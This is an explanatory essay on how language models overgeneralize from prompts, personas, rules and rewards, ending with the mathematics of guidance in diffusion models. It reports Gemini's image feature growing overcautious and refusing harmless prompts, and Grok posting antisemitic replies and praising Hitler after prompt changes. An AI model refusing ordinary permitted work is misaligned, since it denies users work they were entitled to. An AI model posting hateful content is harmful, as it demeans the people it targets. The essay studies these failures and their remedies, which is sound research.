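In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each setting. When they requested "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. When they requested it more than 50% of the time, the models answered "1" almost every time.

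A model that goes straight to its answer will say "1" 49% of the time only if its logits for the two digits differ by ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap must have been much larger, because raising its temperature from 1 to 2 made almost no difference. If the gap is 10, for instance, doubling the temperature reduces the effective gap to 5, and the less likely digit still appears less than 1% of the time.

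In a task from genetics, the right policy was to assign an ambiguous piece of RNA to gene A 40% of the time. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested on it worked out the 40%, but then almost never chose A. It is unclear whether they had the skill to carry out the policy. In their chat interfaces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could produce the right frequencies by writing code, but then another program makes the random choice. These models may never have learned to set two logits almost equal after a line of reasoning has named the better option.

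The models tended to pick the most probable option, and this habit was stronger than their preferences for particular words. When asked for "sun" and "moon" at 50% each, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always chose "sun". When Yang and Zhang lowered the requested share of "sun" to 49%, the model never chose it. They suspect that training on questions with a single correct answer causes this habit. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training.

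Asking for several answers in one reply brings the average closer to the requested rate, because the model can compensate for its earlier choices, but it also makes the results too regular. If each of ten digits independently has a 15% chance of being "1", exactly one "1" should appear in about 35% of replies. Most of the models gave exactly one far more often than that, and Qwen 3 gave none in nearly 99% of replies. For an instruction like the one about the discount, it is safer to have ordinary software make the random choice and then tell the model what to do.

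### Why the familiar answer wins

There is good evidence that models recall stock answers. Fascendini and colleagues found that the better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. In the table, the models that memorised the most riddles also tend to do worst on the altered ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 51 points higher on the altered versions. Memorising a riddle therefore makes a model more prone to give the stock answer, but something else determines whether the model checks that the answer fits. Fascendini and colleagues don't identify what Gemini 3.1 Pro does differently.

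A more charitable explanation is that the model is correcting for a likely user mistake. Suppose that for every person who types the Monday version of the cowboy riddle on purpose, twenty meant to type the famous one and slipped. Then "Sunday is the horse" is the answer most of them wanted. A pure predictor would make the same inference from a prompt to its most likely source. Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this objection and reply that even if the inference is rational, the models still aren't checking what the question requires. That seems to describe the models correctly, but it doesn't show that they serve the average user badly.

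Other results limit how much this explanation can cover. One ReasoningTrap puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, yet a model treated that statement as a typing error. People do not type such a sentence by accident, nor do they accidentally spell out a new order of operations in a maths problem. Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and to follow the instructions as given. On altered problems from a mathematics competition, its accuracy, again counting only attempts that recognised the conditions, rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording. If suspicion of a typing error were the whole cause, the note should have helped much more. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues got gains of 5 to 10 points in the small open models by forbidding assumptions and outside knowledge.

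Long reasoning can make the problem worse, but it doesn't always. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models usually did worse than ordinary ones. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, however, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Those two models differ in more than their reasoning, so it is fairer to compare a single model with its thinking mode on and off. On the ReasoningTrap puzzles, thinking lowered accuracy from 74% to 38% for Qwen3-32B and from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but made no real difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

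Long reasoning may make the problem worse by giving the model more chances to drift. Jang and colleagues measured how much of the reasoning resembled the solution to the original problem, and in the more advanced reasoning models this share grew as the reasoning went on. Cutting Qwen3-32B off early raised its accuracy on the altered competition problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 75% to 31%, so it is a poor remedy. Long reasoning can't be the root cause, because the problem also appeared in the riddle experiment, where all nine models answered with extended reasoning turned off.

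People looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models, which is evidence against the idea that the riddles would mislead any reader. But the comparison is uneven. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the people had no stock answer, and they had unlimited time. Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might well say "the horse" before noticing "Monday". A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles by heart, or riddles that the models have never seen.

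### How far the effect has shrunk

Newer models have generally done better, but unevenly. On Malek and colleagues' puzzles, the gap between original and easy versions was 56 points for GPT-4o and 13 for o3. In the riddle experiment, the gap was 47 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on the altered riddles than the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap of all, at 63 points. General ability is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will follow an instruction that conflicts with something it has memorised.

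The riddle experiment dates from June 2026, before the strongest current models, and its figures cover only quick answers. With extended reasoning, the same nine models might have detected more of the changes, or reasoned their way back to the original trick answer. The altered riddles and their answers are now public, so later models may have been trained on them. A good score on these 30 items would then be weak evidence that the habit has gone, and a developer testing for it would do better to alter a different well-known problem.

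## Overgeneralization from personas and rules

The altered riddles show models completing a familiar pattern when the text describes something else. Models can do the same with descriptions of people. *Alignment fine tuning is character writing*, an essay on chatbot personalities, gives a small example in which language models played a story character from a 300-word description that made her half French. In reply to the first message, she started talking about wine and cheese, though nothing had led up to the subject.

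When a model overgeneralizes from a persona, the unrequested traits usually come from a stereotype. A model can also overgeneralize from a rule. For example, a company might tell its assistant to recommend seeing a doctor whenever a user describes symptoms, and the assistant might then recommend one to a novelist whose character has a cough.

No description specifies every trait of a person, so the model has to draw the rest from P(trait | description), which reflects how often each trait occurs with that description in its training data. This becomes a problem when the model gives nearly every character who fits the description the most common trait, or when a common trait displaces one that the prompt explicitly requested.

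### Personas whose traits rarely occur together

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested whether a stereotype can displace a requested trait. They call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in surveys of real people, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Many real people fit such personas. In a Pew Research Center survey, 44.5% of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

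Each persona in the test combined a demographic with a stance. The demographics came in three pairs: liberal and conservative, black and white, male and female. For each pair, the researchers took 20 relevant stances on which the two groups differed most in Pew's data. Each stance appeared once with the group more likely to hold it, once with the group less likely to hold it, and once with no demographic. Seven models wrote 50 statements for each version of the prompt, or 105,000 in total. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested stance or its opposite, and its judgments closely matched human ratings.

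| Share of statements with the requested stance | No demographic | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap between congruous and incongruous personas is 9.7 percentage points. Difficult stances can't explain it, because the same stances appear in all three columns. The models' own opinions don't explain much of it either, since a model's answer to the original survey question matched the side it was easier to steer towards only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The mismatched demographic itself seems to cause the gap, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize from it.

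A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose four in five liberals oppose higher military spending, so the word "liberal" alone gives odds of 4 to 1 against the requested stance, which is support. The prompt states the stance outright, so those odds should no longer matter. If the model instead treats the statement as evidence worth 20 to 1, the combined odds are 20/4, or 5 to 1, in favour, and it writes the wrong stance one time in six. For a conservative, with the initial odds reversed, it would do so about one time in eighty. These errors would look like under-steering, although they come from overgeneralizing about a demographic.

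Part of the gap may come from the scoring. GPT-4 had to choose one of two opposing stances, and its disagreements with human raters often involved statements that mentioned both. A liberal who supports a larger army but would prefer diplomacy is a believable character, and GPT-4 could have counted some such statements as failures.

The most steerable model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also expressed the narrowest range of views. Its steerability was 100% on congruous political personas and 83.5% on incongruous ones, but the average distance in meaning between pairs of its statements for the same persona was only 0.186, compared with 0.353 to 0.535 for the other six models. The steerability score doesn't measure this variety, so a model could get a perfect score by writing the same sentence fifty times. Someone who uses a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo to simulate a hundred liberal voters may find that they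 all take the right stance but mostly give the same reason for it.

All seven models date from 2023, and each wrote only single statements. Newer models may well have a smaller gap on this task, but longer conversations give the stereotype more chances to return.

### Keeping an unusual persona intact

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to fix the problem through training. They define incongruity for individual answers. Given a backstory B and a question q, p(r | B, q) is the share of people with that backstory who give the answer r. An answer is incongruous if it is the persona's true answer but p(r | B, q) is low. In their example, a climate activist supports strong emissions policy but opposes phasing out coal because they worry about the stability of the electricity grid. Most people with that backstory would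 favour the phase-out, and a model tends to answer as they would.

If the backstory in this example mentions only the activism, "yes" is the best available guess, and a model that gives it has made a reasonable prediction about an unusual person. Liu and colleagues put the atypical stance in the prompt, so a model that missed it had contradicted its instructions. But many backstories in the newer study give little more than a political leaning and an income. The study counts 61% of its 9,106 answers as incongruous because they differ from the most common answer in the person's group. With four options, the most common answer can easily be one that less than half the group chose.

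The method, QuirkyMind, leaves the language model's own weights frozen but trains small components around it, so it goes beyond steering in the strict sense. It has three steps:

1. A separate network compresses the backstory and the question into a summary. An adapter turns the summary into 32 soft tokens, which are vectors that the model receives as if they were words. The model gets these together with the ordinary text.
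2. The model goes through a simulated interview. At each turn, training pulls its internal state towards the answer the real respondent gave and away from the other options. The loss is −log(exp(s(r)) / Σ exp(s(r′))), where s(r) measures how closely the internal state matches the correct answer r, and the sum runs over all the options r′. This is softmax again, applied to answers instead of tokens. A second, next-token loss trains the adapter to help the model express the answer in words.
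3. Further small trainable matrices adapt the model to a particular task, such as answering survey questions or writing in the persona's voice.

The survey results for two of the three models were as follows:

| Correct answers | Congruous | Incongruous |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, backstory only | 29.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, QuirkyMind | 39.8% | 36.5% |
| Mistral, backstory only | 28.5% | 26.8% |
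| Mistral, QuirkyMind | 40.6% | 38.2% |

The figures for the third model, Llama 3.1, are inconsistent. Its overall accuracy is 40.7%, but its accuracy on the two groups is 35.4% and 33.9%, and the overall figure can't be higher than both group figures.

QuirkyMind improved accuracy on incongruous answers by 9 to 11 points, a substantial gain for models that started near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But it helped slightly more with congruous answers, so the gap between the two widened from 1.5 to 3.3 points for Qwen and from 1.7 to 2.4 for Mistral. This looks more like a general improvement at predicting people than a specific fix for stereotyping.

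Chu and colleagues sorted about 400 errors by cause. Only 12.5% came from a persona with conflicting views collapsing into a consistent one, while the largest group, 36%, came from the persona fading as the conversation grew longer. On a second dataset of mostly ordinary personas, QuirkyMind produced more varied text than standard fine-tuning but also scored higher on a measure of stereotype exaggeration (0.862 against 0.725).

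### Google's rule about showing a range of people

Image generators also fill in traits. If a user asks for a picture of football players without specifying ethnicity, the model has to supply one. If it always supplies the most common one, the players look alike in every picture. Google tried to prevent this in the image feature it added to its Gemini app in February 2024, but the correction also affected requests where it didn't belong. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

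Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for a person walking a dog may want variety. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as prompts that named a specific kind of person (for example, a white veterinarian with a dog) or were set in a particular culture or historical period.

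Google wanted to change P(ethnicity | prompt) only where the prompt leaves ethnicity open. But a prompt can settle ethnicity without mentioning it. For example, the setting in a request for a medieval English king implies a good deal about the king's ethnicity. A rule that looks only for explicit mentions would miss this. To take the setting into account, a rule has to rely on the same associations that produce stereotypes elsewhere.

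Raghavan also said that over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. This was overgeneralization too, because caution meant for a few risky requests spread to ordinary ones.

Raghavan did not say what the tuning was. It could have been further training, a hidden instruction, or software that rewrote users' prompts, and each would need a different fix. His account shows that the rule was applied too broadly, but not whether the model misapplied a sound rule or Google wrote a rule with no exceptions.

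### Grok's posts of May and July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to posts on X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a user who asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate and got an answer that didn't mention baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The instruction concerned one topic but affected replies on many others, so this is a fairly clear case of a rule applied too widely. Without the exact wording, however, nobody outside xAI can tell whether the instruction was meant to apply only to relevant questions.

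The July episode was worse, and its cause is harder to establish. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. Two competing explanations attribute this behavior to different sets of instructions.

Press reports focused on Grok's system prompt, which xAI publishes. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), over the weekend xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated, and removed it on the Tuesday of the outburst. CBS News carried an analysis that called this instruction and another about biased media likely key factors in the outburst.

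xAI blamed something else. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company described a code change that had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours. It said it had identified three lines as responsible through ablations, which are tests that remove one part at a time. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. In xAI's view, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in the thread.

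The order of events matters for judging these explanations:

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Saturday 5 | Grok tells a user about "subversive tropes" in Hollywood films |
| By Sunday 6 | Asked which group is behind them, Grok points to Jewish executives |
| Sunday 6, 7:01 pm Eastern | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the published prompt |
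| Monday 7, 11 pm Pacific | The code change adds the old instructions |
| Tuesday 8 | Grok praises Hitler; xAI removes the published line and disables Grok on X |

Fast Company (2025) dates the first Hollywood reply to the Saturday, and Ha (2025), in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, reported the second on the Sunday. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* gives the time of the published change and allows that xAI may have made other changes without publishing them. xAI's full statement, reposted as *Groks instructies*, gives the time of the code change.

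Grok therefore repeated an antisemitic trope at least a day before the change xAI blames, and probably before the published line appeared. Neither set of instructions explains that reply. It may have come from an unannounced part of the 4 July update, from training, or from the user's leading question about "a particular group" that runs Hollywood. The later posts were far more extreme, so the old instructions could still explain the escalation.

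Other objections concern the two explanations themselves. The historian Angus Johnston, quoted in *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025), pointed to an antisemitic exchange that Grok started with no bigoted post before it. Copying the tone of a thread can't explain that case, although the line about not being afraid to offend might. Before xAI published its explanation, Solomon Messing of New York University said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that the published line was unlikely to be the whole cause and that a change in training was more likely. He reasoned from how companies usually prevent hate speech and had no access to Grok's training. xAI maintains that the cause was independent of the underlying model.

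There is good evidence that prompts alone can change Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, though it still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. But a political slant on survey questions is very different from praise for Hitler, and the test did not recreate the X threads where Grok posted that praise.

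xAI's later treatment of the published line doesn't settle the matter either. The Decoder reports that xAI restored it on 15 July, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes it from the prompt for the newer Grok 4, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* describes an update that appeared to remove such permissions. Restoring the line would suggest that xAI did not consider it the main cause. It would not prove this, because by then xAI had also changed the model and introduced measures against hate speech.

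A convincing test would run the same version of Grok on the same threads four times, with the published line, the old instructions, both, and neither. Counting the hateful replies in each condition would show whether either text was enough alone or both were needed. xAI's ablations may have included such a test, but its statement gives no counts. The evidence supports the view that the instructions contributed, but it doesn't establish how much they contributed, which text mattered most, or how much depended on training.

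### How a reward for one personality spread to the others

Deleting an instruction from a prompt ends its effect on new conversations, but the effects of training last longer. OpenAI found this when its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to Nerdy, one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy relied on a system prompt and on training that rewarded the model for following it.

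The Nerdy persona's system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor who acknowledges that the world is strange. The passages OpenAI quotes from it do not mention goblins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere (66.7/2.5 compared with 33.3/97.5). The other third of the mentions appeared in responses to users who had not chosen Nerdy.

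To find the cause, OpenAI compared reward-training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The reward was supposed to measure playfulness, and references to creatures evidently scored well on it, though nobody had decided to reward them.

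OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In the ideal formula for reward training, the probability of a response to a prompt changes only through the reward for that response to that prompt, so a reward applied only under Nerdy should not affect other conversations. In practice, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For instance, if the share of answers mentioning creatures rose from 1% to 5% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05% without it.

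We would expect equal proportional growth if training had raised the logit of "goblin" by about the same amount everywhere. Adding δ to the logit of a rare word multiplies its probability by roughly exp(δ), whatever the starting value, so a fivefold increase needs a δ of about 1.6. The model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the reward didn't penalise a change that affected both. OpenAI doesn't report the logits, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

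The habit could then reinforce itself, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later instruction tuning. If the rewarded outputs mention goblins more often, so will the examples, and a model trained on them learns to use the word routinely. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with other overused creatures such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

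That increase is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. The evidence for exactly how it spread is weaker. OpenAI does not describe training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, and its figures don't separate direct transfer during reward training from the reuse of outputs as training examples. The company concludes only that the evidence overall suggests transfer from the Nerdy training.

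Developers have to find and fix a trained habit like the goblins differently from a problem caused by a prompt. xAI could look for the cause of Grok's posts by removing lines from the prompt, then delete the lines responsible. Removing the Nerdy prompt from a conversation would not have removed the goblin habit, because it was already in the weights. OpenAI had to audit its rewards and training data, then remove the faulty reward and filter out examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins.

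### Feedback that applies only sometimes

Users also give corrections that are meant for only some situations. Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, use the example of a user who tells a model not to use emojis when drafting emails to the user's boss. This correction shouldn't affect messages to friends. The researchers found that putting such feedback in the prompt led models to apply it where it wasn't relevant.

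Their method, C3PO, turns one piece of feedback into a small training set. A language model writes some prompts where the feedback applies and others where it doesn't. Training then makes the revised answers more probable than the originals on the relevant prompts, and keeps the model close to its original answers on the rest. In outline, the loss is

L = L_change(prompts in scope) + λ × L_keep(prompts out of scope),

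where λ sets the importance of leaving other behaviour alone. C3PO followed the feedback about as well as prompting did and reduced overgeneralization by 30%.

The Nerdy reward seems to have lacked the second term. If OpenAI had also trained the model to keep its original answers without the Nerdy prompt, the goblins would probably have spread less during reward training. But the term would not have stopped them from spreading through reused outputs unless OpenAI had also checked those. C3PO can only protect behaviour represented by the out-of-scope prompts it generates, so a side effect may still appear in a case nobody thought to include.

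### Whether the instructions were simply badly written

Some of these models arguably did what their instructions asked, which would put the fault with the people who wrote the instructions. A chatbot told to reflect the tone of a post is complying when it gives a hateful reply to a hateful post. The blogger Sean Goedecke calls Grok's behaviour a failure "of degree, not of kind", because, he argues, Musk wanted a more right-wing chatbot, just not that right-wing. A prompt meant to increase a trait slightly can easily increase it a lot.

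The reply doesn't work for the personas in Liu and colleagues' test, because those prompts stated the stance outright and a model that wrote the opposite had not followed them. It works much better for Chu and colleagues' survey questions, where a short backstory often gives no sign of the unusual answer. The half-French character falls in between. The description neither requested wine and cheese nor ruled them out, and the essay's author concludes that 300 words are too few to define a character.

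Whether Grok overgeneralized or its instructions were badly written depends on which instruction was responsible. The published line allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated. Praise for Hitler doesn't meet that condition, so if this line was the cause, Grok applied the permission without its condition. The line about tone had no such condition, so the claim that it was badly written is more convincing. But a new employee told to match customers' tone would not repeat their slurs, because people read an instruction together with everything else they know about the job. People who write instructions rely on this because they can't list every exception. An instruction that is adequate for a person may therefore be inadequate for a model that infers fewer of those exceptions.

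The goblins can be divided in a similar way. With the Nerdy prompt, the model learned what a badly designed reward encouraged. The Nerdy reward didn't apply without the prompt, so the spread to other conversations was a failure of generalization, which a better description of the Nerdy style might not have prevented.

The distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If the text covers a case that its author would have excluded, rewriting it takes little effort and may be enough. If the text already excludes the case and the model applies the text to it anyway, stronger wording may help a little, but the developer will probably need further training or a separate filter on the output. Tests that include cases just outside the intended scope can reveal either fault before release. To tell the two faults apart, a developer can add the missing exception to the text and run the same cases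 again.

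## What the guidance scale does in diffusion models

The guidance scale γ enters a diffusion model's sampling rule in a one-line formula, so in simple cases mathematicians can calculate how a larger γ changes the output. They have found that guidance can distort the output even when the network has learned every score perfectly, but their results differ on how large the distortion is and when it disappears.

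### From a classifier to a difference of scores

Guidance originally relied on a classifier, a second network that estimates how probable a label is for a given picture. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) credits this classifier guidance to Dhariwal and Nichol, who proposed it in 2021. It follows from Bayes' rule. If x is the picture at some noise level and y is the label, then p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) / p(y). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on x:

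∇ₓ log p(x | y) = ∇ₓ log p(x) + ∇ₓ log p(y | x).

The first term on the right is the score of a diffusion model that ignores labels. The second comes from the classifier and points towards pictures that look more like y. Developers have to train the classifier on noisy pictures because they use it from the earliest steps, when the picture is nearly all noise.

Classifier guidance multiplies the classifier's term by γ. At γ = 0 the label has no effect, and at γ = 1 the formula gives the exact conditional score. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) notes that practitioners usually set γ above 1. They accept inexact conditional sampling and some loss of variety to get more convincing pictures.

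Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to do without the classifier. Rearranging Bayes' rule turns the classifier's term into a difference of two scores, ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − ∇ₓ log p(x). Substituting this into the guided score gives

s_γ(x) = γ ∇ₓ log p(x | y) + (1 − γ) ∇ₓ log p(x).

One network can supply both the conditional and unconditional scores if developers replace the prompt with a blank in some training examples. At a guidance scale of γ = 7.5, the sampler takes 7.5 times the conditional score and subtracts 6.5 times the unconditional one. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) describes a scale above 1 as also moving the picture away from what the model would produce without a prompt.

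Many papers instead use w = γ − 1 and write the guided score as (1 + w) times the conditional score minus w times the unconditional one, so w = 0 gives plain conditional sampling. The same letter can stand for either γ or γ − 1. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) uses ω for γ − 1, while *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) uses ω for γ itself, so ω = 3 in the first paper is equivalent to ω = 4 in the second.

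A small increase in guidance can greatly improve a model's pictures. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of DiT-XL/2, which generates pictures for the labels of the ImageNet photo collection. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 cut its Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, from 9.62 to 2.27 (lower is better). If the network's score estimates were perfect, γ = 1 would already reproduce the real distribution, so the improvement must come from offsetting the network's errors.

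*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) distinguishes this benefit from another possible one, that people may prefer the distorted distribution. For example, if the training pictures are cluttered web images, a sampler that favours clean pictures of a single subject will produce better-looking images than a faithful one.

Guidance doesn't improve every picture. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* shows that guidance lowers the average of 1 / p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability a classifier gives that picture x matches label y. This average depends mostly on the worst pictures. Suppose two pictures have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, which makes the average about 51. If guidance changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the average falls to about 6, even though the first picture got worse.

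### The tilted distribution

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the guided score for clean pictures is the score of

p_γ(x | y) ∝ p(x | y)^γ × p(x)^(1 − γ).

The tilted distribution multiplies the conditional probability of each picture by (p(x | y) / p(x))^(γ − 1), so it favours pictures that the prompt makes much more probable. At γ = 3, a picture that the prompt makes four times as probable gains a factor of 16, and one that it makes twice as probable gains a factor of 4.

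In the simplest case, a picture is a single number. Without a prompt it follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the prompt it follows N(1, 1). The logarithm of the tilted density is then, up to a constant,

−γ(x − 1)²/2 − (1 − γ)x²/2 = −x²/2 + γx − γ/2 = −(x − γ)²/2 + constant.

This is N(γ, 1), so the centre moves in proportion to γ while the spread stays the same. At γ = 7.5 the centre is 6.5 standard deviations above the conditional mean. Plain conditional sampling would produce a value at least that high about once in 25 billion attempts.

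The example overstates the tilt for a real label. Here the ratio p(x | y) / p(x) is exp(x − 1/2), which grows without limit. If y is one of several classes, the ratio equals p(y | x) / p(y) by Bayes' rule, so it can't exceed 1 / p(y). For a class that makes up a tenth of the data, that limit is 10. The tilt therefore levels off once a picture clearly belongs to the class. But the limit holds only if the conditional and unconditional scores are consistent with each other, and training doesn't guarantee that.

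### Why the sampler misses the tilted distribution

A diffusion sampler needs the right score at every noise level. To sample the tilted distribution, it would need the scores obtained by tilting the clean data and then adding noise. Guidance instead adds noise to the two distributions and then tilts them, which generally gives different scores.

Bradley and Nakkiran show that the order of tilting and adding noise matters, using a conditional distribution of N(0, 1) and an unconditional distribution of N(0, 2). At γ = 3 the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.5, so adding noise of variance 1 should give 1.5. Guidance instead adds the noise first, which gives variances of 2 and 3, and then tilts the noised distributions, which gives a variance of 1 / (3/2 − 2/3), or 1.2. The guided score at this noise level therefore pulls the sample towards the centre too strongly.

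The result also depends on the sampler. DDPM adds fresh random noise at every step, while DDIM is deterministic, so its starting noise determines the final picture. Without guidance, the two samplers produce the same distribution when the steps are small enough. With guidance, Bradley and Nakkiran derive a variance of (2 − 2^(2 − 2γ)) / (2γ − 1) for DDPM and 2^(1 − γ) for DDIM, whereas the tilted distribution has a variance of 2 / (γ + 1).

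| Variance of the output | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Guided DDPM | 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Guided DDIM | 1 | 0.25 | 0.011 |

These figures assume perfect scores and infinitely small steps, so better training would not bring the three rows together.

The earlier example, with N(1, 1) and N(0, 1), is an exception where guidance does reach the tilted distribution, N(γ, 1). Adding noise of variance t to the two original distributions gives N(1, 1 + t) and N(0, 1 + t). Tilting these gives N(γ, 1 + t), which is also the result of adding the same noise to N(γ, 1).

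A formula that Jiang and Ma derive for deterministic samplers explains why. The density that guidance actually samples is proportional to

p(x | y)^γ × p(x)^(1 − γ) × exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ g(t)² ‖d(t)‖² dt),

where d(t) is the gap between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that ends at x, and g(t) sets how fast noise enters at time t. The last factor makes an output less probable if its path crosses regions where the two scores disagree. When the gap is the same everywhere, as in the exception, every output gets the same penalty, and the penalty disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

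Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The condition makes four neighbouring points twice as probable as the other six. The tilted distribution gives those four points equal probability at any γ, because the condition affects them equally. In simulations with exact scores, the rarest of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common at γ = 3 and only 10% as often at γ = 9. The two points at the ends of the group, next to the less probable points, became rare. The formula predicted the simulated distributions to within a total variation distance of about 0.02.

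### Guidance as denoising and sharpening

Bradley and Nakkiran also describe what guided DDPM does, beyond what it fails to do. In the limit of small steps, a DDPM step moves the picture along the full score, while a DDIM step moves it along half the score. The guided score can be split into two halves,

γ s_y + (1 − γ) s = ½ s_y + ½ [(2γ − 1) s_y + (2 − 2γ) s],

where s_y is the conditional score and s the unconditional one. The first half is a DDIM step for the plain conditional distribution. The second half, together with the fresh noise, is a step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts uphill in log probability and that, given enough steps, samples from whatever distribution supplies its score. Here that is the tilt of the noisy distributions with a scale of 2γ − 1. Guided DDPM therefore alternates between a predictor, which removes some noise, and a corrector, which sharpens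 the result.

At γ = 7.5 the corrector's scale is 14, far higher than the nominal scale. But the sampler takes only one infinitesimal corrector step at each noise level, so the random walk never converges to its target distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran tested more corrector steps on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Extra steps tended to improve image quality, and a higher γ tended to improve how well the image matched the prompt. With enough corrector steps, the sampler sometimes produced good images at γ = 1. The equivalence holds only for the random sampler, and deterministic samplers are more common in practice.

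### Samples at the edge of the data

With two classes, the guided score has a form that shows when guidance acts. Let q be the probability that the noisy picture x belongs to the other class. The unconditional score is then (1 − q) times the score of the requested class plus q times the score of the other class, and the guided score becomes

s_γ = s_requested + (γ − 1) × q × (s_requested − s_other).

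The extra push is strong while the picture could still belong to the wrong class, and it fades as q approaches zero. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) illustrates this with narrow clusters around −1 and 1, where a large guidance scale bends the paths away from the midpoint.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, worked out where such paths end. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

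- The data is one-dimensional, with two equally common classes on separate intervals, [α₁, α₂] and [−α₂, −α₁].
- Densities in the two intervals differ by at most a fixed factor.
- The sampler is deterministic and uses exact scores.

As γ grows, a sample for the positive class lands close to α₂, the edge farthest from the other class, with probability approaching 1.

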